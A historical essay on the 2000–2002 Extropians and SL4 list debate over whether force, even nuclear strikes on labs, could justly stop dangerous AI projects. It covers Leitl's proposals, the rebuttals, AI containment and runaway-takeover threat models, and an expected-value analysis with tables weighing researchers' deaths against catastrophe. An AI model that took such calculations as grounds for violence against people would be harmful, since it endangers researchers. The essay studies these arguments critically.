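# Force against unsafe AI projects: the debate of 1999–2002 and its later counterparts

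## Who was arguing about AI in 2000, and what did they fear?

Coercive intervention against artificial intelligence means the use or threat of force, by private individuals or states, to stop an AI project. People seriously debated it well before capable AI systems existed. In September and October 2000, members of the Extropians email list argued over whether someone should destroy an AI laboratory that seemed capable of ending the world, with nuclear weapons if necessary. No such laboratory existed, and nobody carried out an attack. Many of the same arguments returned from 2023 onward, in debates over proposals to cap the computing power used for AI and to enforce the cap by treaty, sabotage or air strike.

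The list members of 2000 held an unusual set of beliefs, and the talk of bombs makes little sense without them.

### Two lists and an institute

Two graduate students with no money started the Extropy Institute, which ran the list, as one of them later recalled in a comment at Roots of Progress. By the mid-1990s it was the centre of a small movement that wanted technology to bring longer lives, space travel and minds running on computers, and to bring them soon. Journalists teased the movement. The Observer (1995) ran a cover story about people who looked forward to an end to "the evils of big government and cellulite", and traced their politics to the novelist Ayn Rand and the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek.

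One regular was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist born in 1979. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, counted "intricate and anarchocapitalistic ethics" among the list's favourite topics. Anarcho-capitalism is the view that private contract should replace the state. He also passed on the usual complaints that the list had too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many bad posts. He was still on the list in November 2000, when the organisers proposed to screen newcomers. He objected that the list was mainly useful as the "de facto major rendezvous point for futurists" and that barriers would kill it.

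People who fear a dangerous technology would normally ask a government to regulate it, but few on this libertarian-leaning list trusted governments with that job. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) told supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI development, and to evade the rules if they passed. He had also considered Australia or, if necessary, China as places where an AI project might go to escape hostile legislation.

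In February 2000 a second list, SL4, split off from the first. Its name stood for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much technological change a person could face with "calm acceptance", in the words of the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*. The two lists shared members and, for a while, equipment. SL4 held its first live chat in 2002 on the Extropy Institute's server, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, warned visitors that SL4 was a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one. One participant recalled in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the big topic on SL4 was whether human-level AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Not everyone on the list was gloomy. After Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in the spring of 2000 that new technologies might cause human extinction, Greg A (2000),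 in *Re: washington post article*, replied by promoting his own company's automation software.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence came out of the same circle. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000. The institute's declared purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals stay benevolent as it improves itself. In 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

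The founding also changed the strategy. *Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky had announced on New Year's Day, called for an open-source AI industry with thousands of contributors. By September he had marked large parts of it obsolete because he now thought a small private research team might be enough. A team working in one building would be easier to target than an open-source industry.

Eugene Leitl, who posted from a Munich university address, became the Institute's most persistent critic that autumn and soon proposed destroying the facilities of AI projects he judged dangerous. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that one AI could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. Hal Finney was a programmer who had worked on the encryption software PGP and who later received the first Bitcoin transaction, according to Prisco's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*.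 Samantha Atkins, a different person from Sabine, hoped that humans could gradually merge with their machines. James Rogers and den Otter also took part in the dispute. Den Otter's hostility to the project was familiar enough that Brian Atkins joked in November 2000 about keeping a bunker and a "small arsenal of weapons" in case den Otter or Leitl turned up.

### Beliefs that made force thinkable

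Yudkowsky's plan rested on a "seed AI", a program that starts out "dumber than human" but can redesign itself. Each improved version would make a better redesign, until the program passed human ability. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* gives the Singularity Institute's own short definition of seed AI as AI built for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

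People on the list called what lay beyond that point the Singularity. The term came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that novelists imagining the future ran into "an opaque wall". Vinge joined the list's debate on the subject in September 1998, in which Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued over whether humans could understand their successors at all.

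Yudkowsky thought the climb could be very fast. He imagined seed AI code loose on a worldwide network, plus one nanotechnology laboratory carelessly left online, and told Leitl in August 1999 that it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic" (Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*). Leitl came to agree about the speed. On 2 October 2000 he compared the event to the first self-copying chemistry on the early Earth, which he supposed had burned through the primordial soup like wildfire. He also wrote that he "wouldn't bet my life on it", a notable reservation because he was prepared to recommend force partly on that ground.

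If an AI could improve itself quickly, it seemed to follow that the first one to do so would decide the outcome. Yudkowsky defined success as the existence of "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe". Leitl described a darker version, in which the first AI to begin improving itself wipes out its competitors and only afterwards spreads and splits into many kinds. The outcome would then depend on the character of one program and on whoever built it.

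On 27 September an enthusiast named J. R. Molloy suggested killing an unfriendly AI before it could multiply. Leitl advised against trying this once an AI had spread through the world's networks. He wrote that without concerted action, "local pinpricks" would only annoy it. If he was right, force could work only before launch.

Hanson's doubts challenged the basis of this argument. If many firms and machines improve together, each borrowing from the others, no single laboratory determines the world's future and nobody gains much by destroying one. Members of the list never settled the question. Yudkowsky remembered being alone in defending self-enhancement against "the legions of Hansonians", and he and Hanson were still disputing the speed of self-improvement in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008.

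These people also feared nanotechnology, by which they meant machines that assemble matter molecule by molecule and might be able to copy themselves. "Grey goo", a phrase from the engineer Eric Drexler's writing of the 1980s, was the disaster in which the copies consume the living world. Yudkowsky worried more about deliberate nanotechnological war, so he aimed for a working seed AI by 2010, and by 2005 if possible. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. On that view, an attack on an AI laboratory would do harm even if nobody died in it, because the delay would give a nanotechnological catastrophe more time to happen.

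Leitl instead hoped that uploads, human minds copied into computers, would come first, so that the earliest superhuman minds would be people. But on 27 September he argued that an AI bred from scratch would probably outpace uploads if it arrived early, because they would carry the baggage of human evolution. He thought augmenting living people step by step, as Samantha Atkins wanted to do, would be even slower. It needed risky neurosurgery and a thorough understanding of the brain, and he expected hardly any progress on it in the twenty or thirty years before computers would be powerful enough to breed an AI.

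### Leitl's case against evolved AI

Leitl set out his reasons in a thread titled *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, which began in early September 2000 and peaked between the 26th and the 28th. In much of it he argues with Molloy, whose attitude to building AI was "just do it" (Molloy 2000, same thread).

Both men were talking about evolutionary algorithms. A programmer using one generates many candidate programs, tests them, keeps the best, copies those with random changes, and repeats the process. The surviving programs can be very good at the test even though nobody designed them and perhaps nobody understands how they work. Molloy thought this method could make AI safe, because if people bred millions of AIs and let only the friendly ones reproduce, docility would be in their code after enough generations.

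Leitl's most careful reply, *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (Leitl, 2000), came on 6 September and starts from game theory. Self-interested parties cooperate when they meet repeatedly, can recognise one another, and each gain something from the dealings. Leitl granted that the first two conditions could hold between humans and a superintelligence, but argued that the third could not, because a superintelligence would gain nothing measurable from people, just as a householder gains nothing from an ant colony three streets away. Humans would therefore be either its enemies or beneath its notice.

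He also didn't think culling could work. Someone would have to supervise a billion AIs and certify that none would turn hostile in any possible situation, and he had "not a ghost of an idea" how to do that. On 27 September Leitl wrote that the only AI that mattered was the one that entered the loop of self-improvement, which made Molloy's herd irrelevant. He added that nobody had explained why that AI should stay friendly.

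Leitl thought the flexibility that made a program useful also made it dangerous. A program that could run a factory or trade on the markets could surprise its owner, and one simple enough to predict was hardly worth building. He was relaxed about self-driving cars, which he reckoned needed no more than a bee's brain, but he warned, "Anything much smarter, and open-ended, and you're asking for trouble."

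Samantha Atkins raised the possibility, without much confidence, that an AI might care about people for moral reasons rather than for gain, respecting them as conscious beings or as its creators. On 26 September Leitl answered that the gap in complexity between an AI and humans would probably exceed the one between humans and viruses, and that researchers who study the tobacco mosaic virus do not think about ethics while they do it. He answered the point about creators by asking whether she felt sentimental about cyanobacteria.

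When Molloy demanded a constructive proposal, Leitl wrote on 28 September that he knew of no method for keeping AIs friendly. He said the only course that might work was to build no evolved AI until uploads were mature, and he stressed the "might". In another message that morning, he wrote that he wanted "iron-clad reasons" for expecting friendliness because so much was at stake.

The virus and the ants are vivid analogies, but they rest on the assumption that a machine would weigh other creatures roughly as a busy human does. The game-theoretic argument is better, but it shows only that self-interest would not make an AI kind. It leaves open whether a designer could build the kindness in, and Yudkowsky pressed this point. When asked on 5 September why an AI would not resent serving lesser minds, Yudkowsky replied that such resentment is a product of human evolution and that a designed mind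 need not have it.

Leitl partly agreed with Yudkowsky. On 25 September he remarked that Yudkowsky was right to avoid evolutionary methods, since their products were extremely unlikely to be friendly. They disagreed about whether any other method would work. Leitl saw "every reason to presume" that humans would never write a superintelligence by explicit programming, and would have to copy the brain's development or breed one instead. If he was correct, Yudkowsky could not build his safe design, and his Institute was encouraging people towards the unsafe kind. Developers later took a route that neither man described, adjusting very large networks step by step on data. Although this isn't breeding, it supports part of Leitl's hunch, because nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line.

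### Peacers, Turing Police and the artilect war

The people in the debate had read many of the same novels and used them as shorthand. In Vinge's *The Peace War* (1984), a small group with an irresistible force-field weapon ends war and national governments, then rules as the Peace Authority. Its members, the Peacers, suppress any research that might threaten their monopoly, while amateur engineers carry on in secret and finally rebel. On a libertarian list, "Peacer" was an insult for someone who would hold back technology by force in the name of safety. Leitl told Molloy to read Vinge, but to remember that he was a science-fiction author and "not a biblical prophet".

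William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) introduced the Turing Police, an international agency that hunts down AIs trying to exceed their permitted limits. Its agents find an AI's human accomplice, but the AI kills the agents.

Unlike the novelists, Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher, was making a forecast. He had spent the 1990s on work close to what Leitl feared, trying to evolve neural circuits directly in reprogrammable chips, where evolution could run at electronic speed. He expected such research to produce "artilects", short for artificial intellects, with godlike powers, and he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build them. He called the builders Cosmists and their opponents Terrans, and foresaw a war between them that would kill billions. In his scenario the Terrans must strike early because, as in Leitl's argument, the chance to stop the machines disappears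 once they have outgrown their opponents.

### How far off was any of it?

By the participants' own account, existing programs were very far from the AI they were arguing about. Yudkowsky's candidate for the best existing example of seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI", was Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It had found new tricks in a war game and in chip design, but its source code was not available. Leitl conceded that complex adaptive AI did not exist yet. Molloy declared his affinity with AI but noted that it "does not actually exist".

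The supposed target was tiny. *The Plan to Singularity* had foreseen an institute that would start with one or two full-time developers. The Singularity Institute could not take tax-deductible donations until April 2001, and Flare, the programming language it launched that July as a step towards AI, was dead by 2003. Few people anywhere were working on safety either. When members of the list discussed in October 2000 who was thinking about friendly AI, Brian Atkins named Yudkowsky, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and the AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel, whom Yudkowsky was trying to persuade. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, replied that Minsky had not got very far.

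Yudkowsky was aiming for 2010, and Leitl's estimate for the necessary hardware pointed to a date between 2020 and 2030, so the feared disaster was years away in either case. Force against a harm feared in the future is called preventive, while force against an attack that is about to happen is pre-emptive. Lawyers and moral philosophers have generally found preventive force much harder to justify.

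## What exactly was proposed in 2000?

Leitl made his proposal on 29 September 2000, in the middle of an email about computer worms. A poster called CYMM had told him that nobody could stop people from writing AI. CYMM expected writing it to be "more addictive than heroin", and pointed out that society could not even stop amateurs from writing clumsy viruses.

Leitl began his reply with fairly ordinary measures. He agreed that nobody could stop everyone, but he thought severe penalties would deter some people and a better-defended internet would make an escaped AI easier to catch. Two days earlier he had pictured the first AI on the network spreading mutated copies of itself like a worm. He now wanted the network's defenders to watch for the traffic such a program would produce, close off parts of the network, and restore infected machines to a safe state. "Whether it will be enough in end,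 who knows," he wrote.

CYMM had also objected that a harsher strategy might work against a sovereign state with territory but was hopeless against perhaps 20,000 young people in dormitories and living rooms around the world. Nobody, CYMM wrote, had used it even against the drug producers of the Andes. Leitl answered that he did not have states in mind. "No, I would literally nuke individual facilities," he wrote, if there was a convincing threat. He thought this should be standard procedure for "Armageddon class threats", and he called himself one of Vinge's Peacers.

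Leitl expressed unease about it in the same message. CYMM had predicted a "dirty, Vietnam-style war" against people who believed they had a God-given right to create God, and had suggested that Leitl might enjoy it. Leitl replied that he would not, that he disliked where the logic was leading, and that he thought there must be "a more constructive way out".

Yudkowsky (2000) replied three hours later with *Eugene's nuclear threat*, which gave the thread its name. The title overstates what had happened. Leitl had no weapons, had named no laboratory, and had threatened nobody. Yudkowsky knew this, and remarked that Leitl would thankfully never have authority over nuclear weapons, but he complained that such talk could still make life less pleasant for everyone on the list. The two men were arguing about what someone with the power to destroy a laboratory should do if its work seemed likely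 to end the world. Yudkowsky's answer was to trust the engineers who understood the AI well enough to build it.

Within the hour Yudkowsky wrote again, appealing to the list's politics ("We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope"). He argued that coercion would only make a bad situation worse and asked for no more talk of nuclear threats. That afternoon Hanson challenged Yudkowsky, contrasting his confidence in engineers with his doubt, expressed the week before, that the "Earthweb", an imagined network of people pooling their judgement, would be reliably benevolent. Yudkowsky replied that both engineers and the Earthweb were benevolent most of the time.

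### Which technologies, and who would check

Leitl defended himself over the weekend by arguing that his mistake would kill some researchers, while theirs would kill everyone. On Sunday, 1 October, Yudkowsky replied that Leitl's mistake would involve deliberate murder. He also argued that if everybody followed the same rule, people who destroyed genetically modified crops would be at fault only for failing to bomb Monsanto's headquarters, and anyone who distrusted uploading could kill the people working on it.

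Leitl answered two hours later with his fullest account of what the policy would cover. He put runaway AI first because he thought it worse than grey goo. The policy also covered developers of grey goo if their work was credible. It apparently covered biological weapons laboratories that modified viruses too, which he gave as the exception to his view that genetic engineering was fairly safe. He joked that he didn't subscribe to "the killer tomato theory", and excluded genetically modified crops because even in the worst case they could do far less damage.

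Leitl's test for attacking a technology was how much harm it could do at worst, not whether people disliked it. Few technologies can plausibly kill everyone, so the test answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. But somebody has to estimate the worst case, and a sincere opponent of uploading could judge its worst case to be as bad as Leitl judged AI's.

He said more about consultation than about evidence. In his view, whoever was "in the driver's seat" should not act in haste and should get second, third and fourth opinions, but waiting too long was also a decision. He called mistakes regrettable but unavoidable. He didn't say who should give the opinions, or whether the accused researchers would have a chance to defend themselves. Yudkowsky had already asked on Friday whether Leitl would still bomb a team who told him firmly that they had put great effort into making their AI friendly.

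Leitl said only that the evidence had to be "convincing" or "credible". He was stricter about a forecast by Goertzel, who in an extract from a forthcoming book trusted his intuition that intelligent networks would turn out well. Leitl commented on 4 October that nobody should rely on intuition in such matters, which needed "cold, hard numbers" and a large investment in modelling. He offered no numbers for his own forecast, even though it was supposed to justify killing people.

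Leitl also called his strikes pre-emptive, but that depends on their timing, which he never specified. A strike on a laboratory about to release a dangerous AI would be pre-emptive. However, he thought force would be useless after launch, so anyone following his procedure would have had to act well before they could be sure. That makes most of the strikes he had in mind preventive rather than pre-emptive.

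Leitl seems to be thinking aloud in much of the message. He was glad that nobody on the list was in charge, because this left them free to consider unpopular options several decades before any of the technologies arrived. He said he would drop the violent options if they were stupid, but so far he didn't see why they were. Yudkowsky had remarked, hypothetically, that Leitl's rule would give him the right to kill Leitl on the spot. Leitl took the remark as hypothetical. He replied that he had once worked in an animal research facility and judged the risk worth taking, and that he had never claimed to be exempt from his own rule.

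### From warheads to police

By the next day Leitl had described something closer to law enforcement. Samantha Atkins had accused him of acting out of fear, and of pretending that he could tell safe research from unsafe research and destroy the unsafe kind. In his reply, which survives in her answer of 5 October, Leitl agreed that relinquishment, Bill Joy's term for voluntarily giving up a line of research, would not last. He wanted only "culling of the most dangerous branches", using "the old legislative/executive thing", for a limited time while humanity passed through a "bottleneck of vulnerability".

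That changed who would act. On Friday Leitl had written "I would", and on Sunday he had spoken of whoever happened to be in the driver's seat, but now he meant a government with laws and the means to enforce them. He never said which government, or what it should do about a laboratory in another country. When Brian Atkins pointed out that the real world had no Turing Police and showed no sign of developing any, Leitl answered, "Perhaps there should be one."

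He also suggested that the authorities screen people early in life to find brilliant but disturbed individuals, and lock them up where they could not hurt themselves or anybody else. He said this suggestion would show everyone how evil he was. Samantha Atkins thought it would fail because mentally healthy people also make extremely dangerous decisions. She wanted open research, in which others could notice a dangerous project early, and a vision of the future attractive enough for researchers to follow willingly. She did not reject safeguards altogether, but wanted to exhaust the positive methods first.

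On Monday, 2 October, others on the list were still unsure what Leitl believed. Finney listed the assumptions Leitl's forecast needed, the first being that breeding an AI would work at all. Molloy suggested running experiments to see how a self-enhancing AI would really evolve, which was what Leitl most wanted to prevent. Yudkowsky opened a second thread, *Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, because he had the impression that Leitl expected AI, nanotechnology and uploading all to end in disaster. James Rogers, whose reading was milder, thought Leitl was mainly worried about carelessness, since most AI plans he had seen treated the launch as flipping a switch. Rogers wanted developers to plan it like a military operation and to limit the machine's resources until they had ways of dealing with failure.

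Leitl conceded a great deal in his reply on 3 October, including that he had "no silver bullet". He wrote that humans had evolved to try things before checking whether they were dangerous, and that a few easily identified technologies could now turn one person's small decision into a worldwide disaster. Since people would not restrain themselves, he argued, society would have to use its existing ways of dealing with deviants, and this would be a "nasty, violent and responsible thing to do".

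He then set limits on enforcement. Because the new threats were hard to see, he argued, enforcement would soon reach a point where the authority "breaks more than it accomplishes" and drives people to rebel. "Clearly, we do not want to go there," he wrote. He hoped to reduce the number of places where a disaster could start while the risk was at its highest, but he didn't expect to contain even most of the danger.

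He also did not want anyone to regulate AI until something came close to the danger level, because the field was "already ailing" and programmers did not need "Turing pigs" watching them code. He thought professionals in each field could write the detailed rules, and he gave early credit to the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology and had taken an interest in its safety.

By this point the policy was no regulation below the threshold and violent enforcement above it. Leitl did not explain how anyone would know when a project was nearing the threshold. Someone would have to watch the field in the meantime, and Brian Atkins had already asked whether the government was going to read every line of code that every hacker typed. Leitl's partial answer was that hardware mattered too, since even perfect software on a weak machine would stay below human ability.

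The same day Yudkowsky complained that Leitl had not answered his question, which was how humanity would get past the dangerous period, and where it would be afterwards, if the authorities outlawed nanotechnology, AI and uploading. Leitl's reply, which Finney quoted on 4 October, was that people would upload themselves in large numbers. Once everyone had gone except those who refused and those who resisted with guns, the authorities would lift all restrictions. Leitl said nobody knew what would happen next, but he would not want to be left behind.

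The limited period therefore had an end but no fixed date. Finney couldn't see why that end would be safe. If one upload could improve itself until it dominated everybody, the other uploads would be as vulnerable to it as the people who had stayed in their bodies. He also doubted that most people would agree to be uploaded, because the idea repelled them. Samantha Atkins doubted that the vulnerable period would have any clear end until everyone had a secure backup of themselves. If they were right, the emergency powers might have lasted a very long time.

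### The laboratories he would have left alone

Leitl came closest to defining a threat on 4 October, when he explained why the Singularity Institute wasn't a considerable one. It had few resources, was working on what he called brittle AI (programs that break down outside the situations their designers planned for), and had renounced evolutionary algorithms. He still worried that evolution would get in "via the back door" once the program began rewriting itself, and he asked the Institute to keep revising its plans and keep the system offline.

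He saw the real dangers elsewhere, in researchers like de Garis, especially in the military, and in rogue programmers who used evolutionary methods to write network worms. He didn't discuss how this fitted with his idea of enforcement by the state. If military laboratories were among the most likely places for a disaster to start, the governments he expected to do the culling would also be running some of the most dangerous projects.

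On 6 October Leitl added that Yudkowsky would stay "below my radar screen" as long as he did not acquire very powerful hardware and use it to breed a superintelligence. Together, the two messages give a rough test: evolutionary methods, a great deal of computing power, a network connection, and the intention to go beyond human ability. This is much more specific than a "convincing threat". But the message of 6 October is mostly a long technical sketch of how Leitl would breed artificial creatures himself. It also includes advice on which machine de Garis, whom Leitl had named as a real danger two days earlier, should have bought.

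His own work raised a similar problem. When Brian Atkins asked on 2 October whether he would campaign for controls, Leitl said he was more interested in molecular circuitry (computers built from self-assembling molecules). Yudkowsky asked, "Didn't you just say those labs should be nuked?" Leitl replied that such circuits were no use for making grey goo but were necessary for uploads, and that he could not be held responsible if irresponsible people misused them.

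Yudkowsky seized on that sentence, and Leitl defended himself by comparing his field to recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, which could save a girl from leukaemia or give her Ebola. He admitted that molecular circuits would also be "very handy" for superhuman AI. Yudkowsky answered that inventors were responsible for both the good and bad results of their work, and that technology advanced because the good had nearly always outweighed the bad. Leitl's distinction between a tool and its misuse is reasonable, but he had not extended it to AI researchers.

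### How the thread ended

The argument faded out with no winner. Leitl told Brian Atkins on 2 October that the debate had been fruitful, because its logic had driven him to "adopt a position I formerly wouldn't dream to hold". He found this strange. He had no plans to act on the position, because he said he was "no good at politics" and did not expect the threat to become relevant for two to three decades. He would see then, if his mind was still working. Atkins thought Turing Police were unlikely within that time.

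Two days later, at the end of his message about recombinant DNA, Leitl proposed that he and Yudkowsky "agree to disagree", and hoped both of them were wrong about how dangerous the coming period would be. On 5 October he and Hanson discussed whether AIs would have any reason to treat people well. Leitl thought they might if they grew slowly, but would have no use for people if they grew fast. He recommended caution until somebody knew which it would be.

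Little of the original proposal was left to debate when Hanson replied on 9 October. He said that it was hard to argue against caution, and that he expected AIs to grow slowly enough to learn to return kindness.

### Leitl in 2001 and 2002

Leitl still wanted to delay AI. In April 2001, in a discussion titled *Keeping AI at bay*, he wrote that he did not care what AIs wanted if they were powerful, growing exponentially, and pursuing purposes of their own. He compared his opponents to parents who let their children play Russian roulette. He now thought Bill Joy was "right on the money", although he wanted a postponement: "Relinquishment, shmerlinquishment, just hold the horses until we're ready."

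In September 2000, Leitl had required a convincing threat before anyone used a bomb. He now thought a probability of catastrophe too large to ignore was enough to call an attempt at such an AI a terrible idea. A lower standard makes sense for a delay, which can be reversed. But he didn't say who would impose the delay, or how they would deal with people who refused to wait. Yudkowsky replied that Leitl had not shown that slowing down would reduce the risk at all, and warned that it might push the work to secretive rogue groups.

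In March 2002 Leitl said he could list what people needed to do. Colin Hales, another participant, asked for the list, and on 10 March Leitl sent one "off the top of my head". He wrote that researchers should keep any AI they bred on machines with no outside connection, follow strict containment procedures, and wipe the equipment before reusing it. Nobody should build an AI smarter than a chimpanzee or a dog until people were ready for it. He also wrote that somebody should keep track of AI researchers and of who was buying computer clusters and why, but he again didn't say who should do this.

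He also proposed making the internet more secure, with safer protocols, automatic monitoring, built-in ways to shut parts of it down, and bounties for people who could break it. He even suggested deliberately releasing a self-altering worm, after testing it in a laboratory and fixing most of the holes it found. Eighteen months earlier, he had counted people who wrote evolving worms among the real dangers.

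The rest of the list was about getting out of the dangerous period. Leitl wanted more research on uploading and a foothold in space, using self-reproducing machines. Once uploading worked, a small first group of uploads would act as regulators while as many other people as possible followed them, and then the restrictions would end. This was his plan of October 2000, except that he now said who would be in charge, one of the questions he had left open. That would not have reassured Finney, who feared that a single upload might come to dominate the rest.

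The list doesn't mention bombing or attacking laboratories, but in other respects it goes further than he had in 2000. He had then wanted no regulation until AI approached the danger level, which he thought was decades away. Now he thought the period of high vulnerability was "starting soon", and he wanted to monitor researchers and computer sales before anyone had built anything dangerous. He told Hales that the measures offered no absolute security and that many of them would be unpopular, adding, "I don't like half of it myself."

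## Do the stakes justify killing researchers?

Leitl's proposal of September 2000 would have killed some researchers, whereas the measures on his 2002 list would have cost them money and reduced their privacy. He defended the earlier proposal by comparing two possible mistakes. If he was wrong about a project, the result would be "a bunch of dead researchers who wouldn't listen". If the researchers were wrong, it would be "millions of lightyears of planets full of dead people", because he expected a runaway AI to spread through space and destroy any life it met. "Dunno, these odds sound good to me," he concluded, in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 1 October 2000.

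People often reason like this, and they are often right to. Most people leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, although most alarms are false, because a needless walk to the car park is a minor inconvenience and a real fire can kill. To make this reasoning exact, people usually multiply the harm of each outcome by its probability and compare the totals. Leitl spoke of odds, but he compared only how bad the two mistakes would be, not how likely each one was.

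Yudkowsky disputed both halves of the comparison. He thought that if Leitl wrongly destroyed an AI project, the result could be "a planet full of people who were wiped out by grey goo", because Yudkowsky was counting on AI to arrive before nanotechnology caused a catastrophe. He also thought that only the Earth was at stake, because if one small planet could kill everyone for millions of light-years around, and there were many aliens in range, some other species would already have killed us.

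Leitl replied that the wave of destruction might already be on its way and that nobody could see it coming. But his argument didn't depend on aliens, since the Earth alone held "about 6 billion eggs" in one basket. He said the odds had not moved "a single micron".

### Finney's list of assumptions

Finney addressed the missing probabilities on 2 October. He wrote that an attempt to breed a self-improving AI would end the world only if the method produced an AI at all, the AI met no bottleneck as it improved itself, it wanted to wipe out humans, and it succeeded. He gave reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

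People would first have to reach nearly human-level AI on their own, which they had failed to do for decades. Even then, he doubted that a machine as clever as a person with an IQ of 100 could contribute much to such a difficult project. Smarter minds would also be more complicated. If complexity grew faster than intelligence, each improved version would find it harder to improve itself, and the process would "fizzle out".

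Molloy said this made no sense, because a smarter brain is better at seeing how to improve itself. But Finney had allowed for that, and was asking whether the ability to improve would keep up with the difficulty of improving. Leitl gave a better answer the next day, which was that evolution is "dirt stupid" and yet it produced people. A breeder does not have to understand a mind to breed a better one. That reply works only for evolutionary methods, which were the ones Leitl feared, and only if the breeder has enough computing power to use them.

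On the AI's motives, Finney suggested that even an evolved AI might turn out friendly or find people useful, as in Greg Bear's novel *Moving Mars*, where hidden superintelligences run the Earth behind a society that looks diverse and free. But Finney's version of the assumption about motives was stronger than Leitl needed. An AI that wanted the planet's resources and did not care about people could kill them without wishing to, as Leitl had argued with his ant colony. On the last step, Finney wrote that "Super-intelligence is not omnipotence," noting that the AI would start with physical handicaps and that greater intelligence has not always won in history or in evolution.

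He concluded that "you have to be awfully sure of yourself" to contemplate such final actions under so much uncertainty. He added that visions of the future can be so intense and detailed that people forget the many other possibilities. This is a good warning, since every detail that makes a story more vivid also makes the whole story less likely to be true.

The chance could still be too large to ignore. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four assumptions has an even chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true. (Neither man offered any numbers.) The chance of catastrophe is then one half multiplied by itself four times, which is 0.0625, or one in sixteen. Among the 6 billion people alive in 2000, that comes to 375 million expected deaths, far more than any plausible number of researchers. The table shows how this changes with the chance given to each assumption,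 and how many expected deaths a strike would avert if it had one chance in ten of preventing the catastrophe and no harmful side effects.

| Chance of each assumption | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6561 | about 3.9 billion | about 394 million |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 375 million | 37.5 million |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 600,000 | 60,000 |
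| 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 60 | 6 |

Finney's doubts are enough on their own to defeat Leitl's argument only near the bottom of the table, where each step has about a one in a hundred chance. Few of his reasons supported odds that low. They suggested that each step was uncertain, and the expected deaths are still very high when all four steps are uncertain.

### Would it be bad?

Finney added a fifth assumption, "that this will be a bad thing". He distinguished mindless grey goo wiping out humanity from an "expanding, curious, exploratory" superintelligent form of life taking humanity's place. People already sacrifice less intelligent creatures for more intelligent ones when they eat meat, he argued. He suggested that, seen from far enough away, replacing the human race with something more aware and more conscious "may not be entirely evil", though he said he was not recommending it.

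Samantha Atkins answered that evening that humans are already an expanding, curious and exploratory form of life. She thought the chauvinism lay in treating older forms of life as junk because a newer one thinks faster. She also rejected the comparison with eating. Some people, at times including herself, had given up animal food as barbaric, and she expected that people would be able to synthesise all their food within a few decades. Her main point was that transforming humanity differs from ending it. If the dreams of all the earlier generations led to something that finished humanity forever, she wrote, "It is as bad as it gets." She also asked from what standpoint a human being could step completely outside humanity and judge its destruction acceptable.

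Hanson thought Finney had already described one. Any ethics that values things for reasons other than their human DNA allows for preferring AIs, and the only way to avoid this is to "stack the deck and declare that only humans count". Atkins replied on 5 October that human beings must count centrally in human deliberation. Hanson said that if people have any choice about what to call evil, the question of what should count remains open. He argued that people benefit from helping their children, distant foreigners and animals because they care about them, and that they could come to care about AIs in the same way. Leitl, who agreed with Atkins on this, distinguished AIs from children: "Our children won't eat us, AIs possibly could." He thought it almost an axiom that whatever ends an enjoyable existence is evil.

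Hanson is right that AIs might matter morally, but that is a reason to count them as well as people, and it gives nobody permission to kill people. Parents who are glad that their children will outlive them have not agreed to let the children murder them. Atkins's question about standpoints is weaker than her distinction between transformation and destruction, since people do sometimes judge their own species harshly and seem to make sense when they do. Finney's point affects the calculation a little, because someone who thinks a successor civilisation makes up for part of the loss should count the loss as smaller. But halving it would still leave more than 187 million expected deaths in the example, so the calculation would still favour killing the researchers.

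Atkins is the interesting case, because she rated the catastrophe as highly as Leitl did and still opposed the bombing.

### What a strike would have to achieve

Leitl's comparison depends on two unstated assumptions, both of which can be false: that bombing the right laboratory would prevent the catastrophe, and that bombing the wrong one would at worst kill some researchers.

Let p be the chance of catastrophe if everyone leaves the project alone, and L the number of people the catastrophe would kill. Let s be the chance that a strike prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Let r be the extra chance of catastrophe that the strike creates, and C the number of people the strike kills directly.

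Without a strike, the expected number of deaths is p·L. A strike removes the fraction s of that danger, adds r·L, and kills C people, so the expected number becomes p·(1 − s)·L + r·L + C. The strike lowers the total only if

p·s·L > C + r·L

Leitl's version amounts to setting s to 1 and r to 0. The condition is then p·L > C, and the deaths of a few researchers would almost never outweigh p·L. Even using a warhead that killed 100,000 people, a toll within the range of estimates for Hiroshima, would meet the condition if p were above about one in 60,000.

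The result changes if s is 0.1, which is a reasonable illustration if, for example, ten projects are equally likely to cause the disaster and a strike destroys one of them. If p is 0.0625, the strike lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.00625, or one in 160, so it makes things worse if it adds more than that to the danger in some other way. Suppose delaying AI adds one percentage point to the chance that grey goo or a war fought with nanotechnology kills everyone. The strike then saves 37.5 million expected lives and loses 60 million.

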